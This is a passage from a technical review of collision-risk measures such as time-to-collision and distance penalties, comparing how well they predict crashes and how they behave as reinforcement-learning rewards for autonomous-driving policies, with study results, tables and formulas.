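The selection of harmless encounters may have put TTC at a disadvantage. An encounter qualified only if TTC, two-dimensional TTC or anticipated collision time fell to five seconds or less, so every encounter in the comparison group was already fairly urgent by at least one TTC-type measure. Evasive acceleration played no part in the selection. The authors were also testing their own measure and are applying for a patent on a fast way to compute it.

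### How early the warnings come

Cheng and colleagues set thresholds so that every measure falsely flagged the same share of harmless encounters, which makes the lead times they report the fairest comparison among these studies. The table gives each measure's median lead time for the 658 real crashes.

| Measure | 10% falsely flagged | 1% falsely flagged | 0.5% falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
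| Evasive acceleration | 1.8 s | 1.2 s | 1.1 s |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 1.5 s | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| Anticipated collision time | 1.3 s | 0.5 s | 0.4 s |
| Braking needed, two-dimensional | 1.3 s | 0.7 s | 0.6 s |
| One-dimensional TTC | 0.7 s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |

In city traffic, the 10% threshold would produce a false alarm about every four minutes, and the 0.5% threshold would produce one every 77 minutes. The lower rate is far more tolerable, but at that threshold two-dimensional TTC gives only half a second of warning. Drivers typically need 1 to 1.3 seconds to react, so the warning would come too late for most of them. In that half second, an automatic system braking at 8 metres per second squared could reduce the impact speed by about 4 metres per second.

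The study also measured how much each reading reduces uncertainty about whether an encounter will end in a crash. A reading that removed all uncertainty would score 100%.

| Time before impact or closest approach | Evasive acceleration | Two-dimensional TTC | One-dimensional TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 11% | 4% | 2% |
| 1.5 s | 55% | 32% | 17% |
| 0.1 s | 99% | 97% | 31% |

Three seconds before impact, none of these measures is very informative, probably because the outcome still depends on what the drivers do next. Just before impact, two-dimensional TTC is nearly as informative as evasive acceleration. One-dimensional TTC is a poor signal even then, as we would expect if many of the crashes did not involve one car following another.

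Other studies report longer lead times under looser rules. In Jiao's test, the median lead time at each measure's best threshold was 2.8 seconds for two-dimensional TTC and 2.6 seconds for GSSM. TTC gave at least 1.5 seconds of warning in 86% of the events it detected and GSSM in 82%, so GSSM's advantage was more accurate detection, not earlier warning. These figures exclude the events each measure missed. Most of the events were near-crashes, for which lead time is measured to the moment of closest approach because there was no impact.

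Li and colleagues report the longest warnings. At thresholds where at least 90% of alarms were correct, their score gave an average of 4.3 seconds on the 100-Car data and 6.0 seconds on the SHRP2 crashes. Two-dimensional TTC gave 3.3 and 1.8 seconds. Their network learns from pairs of moments in which one is presumably riskier than the other. A moment closer to a crash outranks an earlier one in the same recording, and any moment from a dangerous recording outranks any moment from a safe one. A smaller gap or a higher closing speed also outranks the original situation. The network turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

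$$P(\text{first is riskier}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two scores. If the first score is higher by 2, the probability is 88%.

Ranking every moment of a dangerous recording above every safe one encourages early alarms. The 100-Car sequences began at least 4.5 seconds before impact, so an average lead time of 4.3 seconds suggests that the alarm was often on from near the start. The network may have recognized dangerous recordings as a whole instead of detecting when the danger began. Its good results on SHRP2, which was not used in training, make it less likely that it had merely learned peculiarities of the 100-Car recordings.

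The same study is a reason to be cautious about results from simulators. Li and colleagues' network scored about 0.20 on real conflicts when trained only on simulated ones, compared with 0.97 when trained on real data. The score measures how well the network avoids false alarms while detecting at least 90% of dangerous events. Adding simulated conflicts to a small set of real ones raised the score from 0.71 to about 0.84, but the benefit disappeared with more real data.

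## What each measure teaches a driving policy

Testing a danger measure on recorded crashes has no effect on the driving being measured. When the same measure becomes a training reward, the policy learns whatever driving lowers it, whether or not a crash becomes less likely. Human drivers who keep a long gap are usually driving carefully, but a policy can also get a long gap by standing still while the traffic drives away. Knox and colleagues connect this problem with Goodhart's law, which holds that a proxy measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

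Penalties for actual crashes have a similar problem. A car that Huang and colleagues trained with only sparse penalties learned to hardly move, covering 14 metres per episode. It still collided about as often as a car that was trained with their own method and covered more than 400 metres.

### The easiest way to lower each number

Suppose a designer replaces the collision term in the Liu reward with the distance factor alone, and the ego car is following another car at a steady speed. The speed term makes each metre of progress worth 0.2, assuming it uses metres per second. Dropping back by a metre therefore costs 0.2 once, but it lowers the distance penalty at every later step. The gap *g* between the bumpers that gives the highest total reward is where the two effects balance:

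$$\frac{e^{-g/L}}{L\,(1-\gamma)} = 0.2$$

Here *L* is the length scale in metres, γ is the discount factor, and the distance factor equals 1 when the bumpers touch.

| Length scale | Best gap, discount factor 0.9 | Best gap, discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3.9 m | 6.2 m |
| 10 m | 16 m | 39 m |

A distance-based penalty with a long length scale makes a patient policy hang back, while a one-metre scale lets the car tailgate. The gap that minimises the penalty is the same at every speed. A gap of 39 metres is a reasonable 1.3 seconds of headway at 30 metres per second, but in a queue moving at 3 metres per second it is 13 seconds, and other drivers would keep cutting in. Because the distance factor is isotropic, a car behind also adds to the penalty. Dropping back from one car may therefore only bring the ego car closer to another, and in dense traffic the surest way to lower the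 penalty is to leave the traffic altogether.

One reward function in the survey by Knox and colleagues gives a car more reward the farther it is from the nearest vehicle. At each step of a planned path, it adds 0.02 for every metre of lengthways distance and 0.1 for every metre of sideways distance. The car gets the maximum of 0.75 when no vehicle is within 20 metres, and 0.35 when it drives level with a car 3.5 metres away in the next lane.

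A penalty based only on TTC leads to the opposite behaviour. With the clipped score and a three-second threshold, the penalty is zero as long as the gap is at least three times the distance the cars close in one second. The ego car can therefore creep up on the car ahead for free, provided it slows its approach as the gap shrinks:

$$g(t) = g_0\, e^{-t/3}$$

The ego car closes the gap from 40 metres to 4 metres in 6.9 seconds, and the Liu speed term would add 7.2 to its reward for that progress. If it then matches the speed of the car ahead, time-to-collision (TTC) becomes infinite and the 4-metre gap incurs no TTC penalty. If the car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the two collide after 1.2 seconds unless the ego car reacts. The policy will learn to leave more room only if cars in the simulator sometimes brake that hard and a separate crash penalty is large enough.

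The distance-and-heading penalty is even more permissive about following. It is zero when the vehicle is behind another car, at any gap and any closing speed, so a policy that controls its own speed can avoid the penalty without slowing down as it approaches.

The ego car also controls one of the headings in the formula. With a half-width of 30 degrees, turning 15 degrees away from an oncoming car halves the penalty, and turning 30 degrees removes it. Swerving is often the right response, but the penalty disappears as soon as the car has turned that far, even if it is still in the other car's path. A policy could therefore turn a head-on crash into an angled one and receive no penalty.

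Designers can add reward terms to close such gaps. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards based on TTC, obstacle distance and time headway. The time-headway reward is meant to discourage tailgating.

### Sanity checks on paper

Some of these faults are visible before training. Knox and colleagues compiled eight sanity checks for reward functions. One is to pick two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way and check whether the reward function ranks them that way too. The values below use a ten-metre length scale for the distance factor and a three-second threshold for time-to-collision.

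| Situation | Distance factor alone | TTC score | Distance-and-heading penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following at 30 m/s, 40 m gap | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Following at 30 m/s, 3 m gap | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting 2 m behind a stationary car | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 m behind a car, closing at 20 m/s | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0 |

Most people would rather follow another car at 40 metres than at 3, and only the distance factor ranks the two that way. They would also rather wait in a queue than close in on a slower car at 20 metres per second. The TTC score matches that preference, but the distance factor rates the queue as about 45 times worse than closing in. The distance-and-heading penalty is the same in all four situations.

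The same check applies to the whole reward, because a good risk term cannot help much if the other terms outweigh it. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate gave the crash a higher total than staying parked.

The Liu reward also fails this check if its speed term uses metres per second. Twenty seconds of undisturbed driving add about 20 points, and a head-on crash then subtracts just over 1. Standing still until the episode ends at 40 seconds subtracts 8. Driving and then crashing therefore scores about 27 points more than staying parked. The crash penalty would have to exceed 28 for staying parked to score higher than this drive. Replacing distance with TTC in the collision term would not fix this.

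A finer version of the check is to calculate the crash rate above which parking earns more reward than driving. One of the two rewards that passed the crash test gives about 0.8 for a successful trip, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for not moving, so driving has the higher expected total as long as no more than about one trip in six ends in a crash. Under the stricter of the two, driving still scores higher than parking at roughly one crash per kilometre, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

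If the crash penalty is very large, a policy that still drives badly may correctly learn not to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or with a small crash penalty that grows to its true weight as the driving improves.

Distance and TTC terms are both forms of reward shaping, which rewards good habits instead of outcomes. Safe forms of shaping, such as the extra term in *ScenePilot*, leave the best policy unchanged. A car that drops back gains reward from such a term once but loses it later, so it has no lasting reason to avoid traffic. Knox and colleagues looked most closely at eight shaped rewards. None of the papers presenting them discussed whether the shaping was safe in this sense, or separated it from the true objective.

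They also treat an incomplete description as a warning sign. Of the ten papers they studied most closely, only one fully described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions for ending a drive. The Liu paper doesn't state its unit of distance, and the choice of unit alone can change the best following gap from 4 metres to 16.

### A risk term shaped like an ellipse

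Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, tested a risk term that avoids several of these faults by adjusting distance for speed and direction. In the CARLA simulator, they trained cars with a camera and a laser scanner to cross junctions without traffic lights. The policy chose a target speed and lane position, and a planner worked out the path. They trained the policy on seven junctions and tested it on three others.

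The risk term treats lengthways and sideways distance separately:

$$P = \frac{1}{\left[1 + (g_x/r_x)^{p_x} + (g_y/r_y)^{p_y}\right]^{4}}$$

Here *g*ₓ and *g*ᵧ are the lengthways and sideways gaps between the two vehicles' bodies. The radii *r*ₓ and *r*ᵧ set how much extra room the car should leave, and the exponents *p*ₓ and *p*ᵧ depend on the kind of encounter. The penalty is 1 at contact. If the vehicles are lined up so that only the lengthways gap matters, the penalty falls to 1/16 when that gap equals *r*ₓ.

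The reward uses the formula twice. The geometric part has fixed radii of 2 metres lengthways and half a metre sideways. The dynamic part sets the radii from a worst case in which the ego car accelerates for 0.3 seconds before braking. For two cars travelling at 6 metres per second, the lengthways radius is about 7 metres when one follows the other and 19 metres when they approach head-on. TTC is infinite for a follower at equal speed, but this reward still penalises following too closely. For crossing vehicles, the dynamic part is a two-dimensional TTC score that starts at seven seconds. The penalty at each step depends only on the most dangerous road user.

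The simplest reward covered traffic rules and progress. An intermediate version added lane keeping, a target speed and comfort, and the full version added the risk term. All three included a penalty for crashing. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

| Density | Outcome | Simplest reward | Intermediate reward | With risk term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Collision | 42.5% | 35.5% | 19.6% |
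| 0.5 | Left the road | 23.2% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.5 | Success | 34.2% | 64.0% | 73.1% |
| 0.75 | Collision | 55.6% | 53.9% | 30.5% |
| 0.75 | Left the road | 17.7% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 0.75 | Success | 26.6% | 45.5% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | Collision | 61.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| 1.0 | Left the road | 16.7% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | Success | 21.2% | 36.3% | 48.4% |

The intermediate reward is the right baseline because it differs from the full reward only by the risk term. It nearly stopped cars from leaving the road but hardly reduced collisions in the two denser settings. Adding the risk term cut collisions by 16 to 24 percentage points. Average speed barely changed, rising from 3.26 to 3.47 metres per second in the lightest traffic and falling from 2.91 to 2.78 in the densest, so slower driving alone does not explain the improvement in safety.

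In the densest traffic, however, collisions fell by 24 points but success rose by only 12, because more cars left the road. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off. The penalty for leaving the road was larger than the one for crashing at 3 metres per second, so a lower penalty does not explain the change. More likely, the risk term gave early warning of vehicles and obstacles but not of the road's edge. The experiment also adds the geometric and dynamic parts together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from distance and how much from TTC.

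### Policies trained with a TTC term

Benabdelouahad and colleagues studied how a TTC penalty changes a network's attention weights, which indicate how heavily the network draws on each part of its input, such as other vehicles or the planned route. One policy learned from penalties for violations and rewards for following the route. Another also had terms for comfort and the speed limit, and a TTC penalty of up to 0.2 per step that began when TTC fell to 1.5 seconds.

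The policy with the TTC penalty gave other road users 5.6% of its attention on average, compared with 4.2% for the policy without it. It also gave them more attention in calm moments in 16 of the 26 scenes suitable for comparison. Benabdelouahad and colleagues call this a "vigilance prior", a habit of watching other vehicles before any danger appears. Attention rose by an average of 151% in those 16 scenes, but that figure leaves out the ten scenes where it fell or did not change, and includes one where it rose by 564% from a very low starting level.

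More attention did not clearly improve driving. Over three training runs each, the policies scored 97.44% with the added terms and 97.26% without them, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. In the 50 scenes used for the attention analysis, the policy with the TTC penalty ended eight drives early by colliding or leaving the road, while the other policy completed all of its drives. That comparison used only one trained network per policy, and the comfort and speed terms may have contributed to the result. The study therefore supports conclusions about the network's attention but does not show that TTC makes driving safer.

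*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes a more recent TTC reward, a fixed penalty of 0.1 for each step with TTC below a threshold that varies between 0 and 10 seconds during training. The penalty for a collision at a speed of 10 is between 1 and 4, equal to 10 to 40 steps below the threshold. A long but harmless approach can therefore incur as large a penalty as a crash. The same problem arises when a value function adds up near misses.

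The emergency-braking study *How to Brake?* combines TTC with distance to cover the case of two cars close together at equal speeds. Three vehicles travel in a line, the first brakes as hard as it can, and the policy controls the middle one. For each neighbour, the risk penalty is

$$\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\text{TTC}}{\tau}\right) + \sigma\!\left(k\,(d_{\text{target}} - d)\right), \quad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

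where τ and *k* set how quickly each part changes. The distance part rises as the gap *d* falls below its target, even when the closing speed is zero. Since the penalty covers both neighbours, the middle car can't escape it by moving away from one and towards the other. In one test, a trained policy accelerated briefly before braking, which kept more room for the vehicle behind.

As printed, the TTC part of the formula has a serious fault. A car that is slowly closing in has a long positive TTC and almost no penalty. If the gap is slowly opening, TTC is negative and the penalty is nearly 1, which is twice its value at contact if the formula's safety buffer is zero. Training on exactly this formula would encourage a policy to keep closing in. The software may treat an opening gap as infinite TTC, which would solve the problem.

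In 10,000 random emergencies with gaps of 5 to 10 metres, braking as hard as possible led to collisions in 94% of cases. The best constant braking rate reduced this to 85%. Two hybrid systems that chose between that rate and a learned policy reduced it to 59% and 60%, and cut average harm by a further 42% to 43%. In another test, a partly trained policy crashed in 75% of cases, compared with 85% for constant braking, but caused 24% more harm on average. None of the tests removed the time-to-collision or distance penalty, so the results support learned braking but don't show what either penalty contributed.

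### Distance against TTC

*Predictive Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles Using Safety Potential* (2025), a study from Yonsei University, comes closest to a direct comparison. It criticizes both distance and TTC because they depend on the geometry of a single moment and can miss how encounters between several vehicles develop. Its alternative, Safety Potential, forecasts how much the vehicles' paths will overlap in the near future and weights moments in that period differently. The policies controlled throttle and braking at a roundabout in CARLA.

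| Safety term in the reward | Success | Collision | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 21.75% | 0.25% |
| Distance | 81% | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| TTC | 88.25% | 10.25% | 1.5% |
| Safety Potential | 94% | 3% | 3% |

The distance penalty prevented nearly as many collisions as TTC, but fewer cars finished. With the distance term, 6.5% of drives ended in neither success nor a collision (last column), presumably because the car ran out of time, as we would expect if the policy hangs back from traffic. The percentages are all multiples of 0.25 points, which would fit 400 test drives per reward. With that many drives, the difference in collisions between distance and TTC could easily be due to chance, but the difference in success is less likely to be.

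Maddumage, Kodagoda and colleagues (2025) made a related comparison for robots that move among people. In *Relative Velocity-Based Reward Model for Socially-Aware Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained four kinds of simulated robot with two rewards under the same starting conditions. The distance reward penalized the robot for coming within 20 centimetres of a person. The other reward used an exponential penalty that extended farther in the direction of relative motion, so a faster approach triggered it from farther away. Training used five pedestrians, and each test below used 500 cases with 15 pedestrians.

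| Learning method | Success, distance | Success, velocity | Average TTC, distance | Average TTC, velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | 41% | 49% | 3.60 s | 4.14 s |
| LSTM-RL | 53% | 68% | 3.02 s | 2.70 s |
| SARL | 69% | 76% | 3.34 s | 3.88 s |
| SOADRL | 51% | 43% | 3.39 s | 4.20 s |

Robots trained with the velocity reward succeeded more often in 12 of 16 comparisons, which covered four methods and four crowd sizes. With this reward, LSTM-RL reached its goal more often but had a shorter average TTC, while SOADRL reached its goal less often but had a longer one. A designer who judged by TTC alone would have picked the worse reward for both methods. Maddumage and colleagues suspected that SOADRL did worse because its training contained no static obstacles. Further training with obstacles removed most of the disadvantage, though the velocity reward still did slightly worse with 20 pedestrians.

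The two rewards differ in range as well as in their use of velocity. The distance penalty starts only in the last 20 centimetres, which two people walking towards each other at 1.5 metres per second each cover in 0.07 seconds. That is about as late as the Liu penalty with a one-metre scale. The designers set the velocity reward to start at about 2.5 metres in the same encounter. Some of its advantage may come from this longer range, which a distance reward could also have.

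*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) separately removes the proximity and TTC terms from a policy that learns to create danger for testing. The policy's score for collisions with the ego car was 0.71 with both terms, 0.40 without proximity and 0.51 without TTC. The share of readings with TTC below three seconds fell more when TTC was removed, from 10.0% to 7.1%, than when proximity was removed, to 9.4%. Optimizing TTC mainly changed TTC, while proximity seemed to matter more for collisions. However, the collision scores varied by 0.20 to 0.27 either way, so it is uncertain which term affects collisions more.

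None of these experiments compares distance with TTC while holding everything else equal. The Yonsei study compares them most directly, but only at one roundabout. A fair test would also have to match the strength and reach of the two penalties, tune each equally well, and repeat the training from several random starts. Otherwise, one measure may perform better only because it was better tuned.

### Combining time and miss distance

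A designer can also combine time and distance in a single cost. Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues (2022), in *RAP*, did this for a planner that chooses a robot's path from predictions of where a person or vehicle will go. Their calculation assumes constant velocities and finds the time *t* until the two are closest and the distance *d* between them at that moment. The cost is

$$J = \exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\lambda_t} - \frac{d^2}{2\lambda_d}\right)$$

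where the two λ constants set how quickly the cost falls with time and distance. An exponential of a sum is a product of two exponentials, so the cost is high only when both the time and the predicted miss distance are small. The readings below use the constants from one of the paper's illustrations, 0.2 for time and 2 for distance.

| Encounter | Time to closest approach | Predicted miss distance | Cost |
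|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, one lane | 1 s | 0 m | 0.08 |
| Head-on, one lane | 0.5 s | 0 m | 0.54 |
| Opposite lanes | 0.5 s | 3.5 m | 0.03 |
| Opposite lanes, drawing level | 0 s | 3.5 m | 0.05 |

Half a second before the cars meet, the centre-distance shortcut gives almost the same time for both head-on encounters, but this cost differs between them by a factor of about 20. The cost also changes smoothly as the predicted miss distance grows, whereas two-dimensional TTC jumps to infinity once the cars' outlines are no longer predicted to meet. When the cars are moving apart, the calculation sets the time to zero and uses their present distance, so the cost falls gradually after they pass.

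The planner in *RAP* weighed this cost against keeping to a target speed of 14 metres per second. Errors in the forecast could still make it drive less safely. With fewer than 16 sampled pedestrian paths from an ordinary prediction model, it underestimated the risk and kept closer to the target speed. Nishimura and colleagues trained the prediction model to produce dangerous paths more often, which made the robot slow down slightly and leave more room. They did not compare the combined cost with distance or TTC alone.

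Multiplying two measures reduces false alarms because either one can cancel the other, but for the same reason the product misses any danger that either one misses. The direction factor cancels the Liu penalty when the ego car follows another car, and the time factor makes the *RAP* cost miss tailgating. A car 6 metres behind another and closing at 0.1 metres per second is more than a minute from its closest approach, so the *RAP* cost is practically zero. Adding the measures, as *How to Brake?* does, keeps the distance penalty active in that case, but it also penalizes a car waiting safely in a queue unless the target distance shrinks as the car slows.
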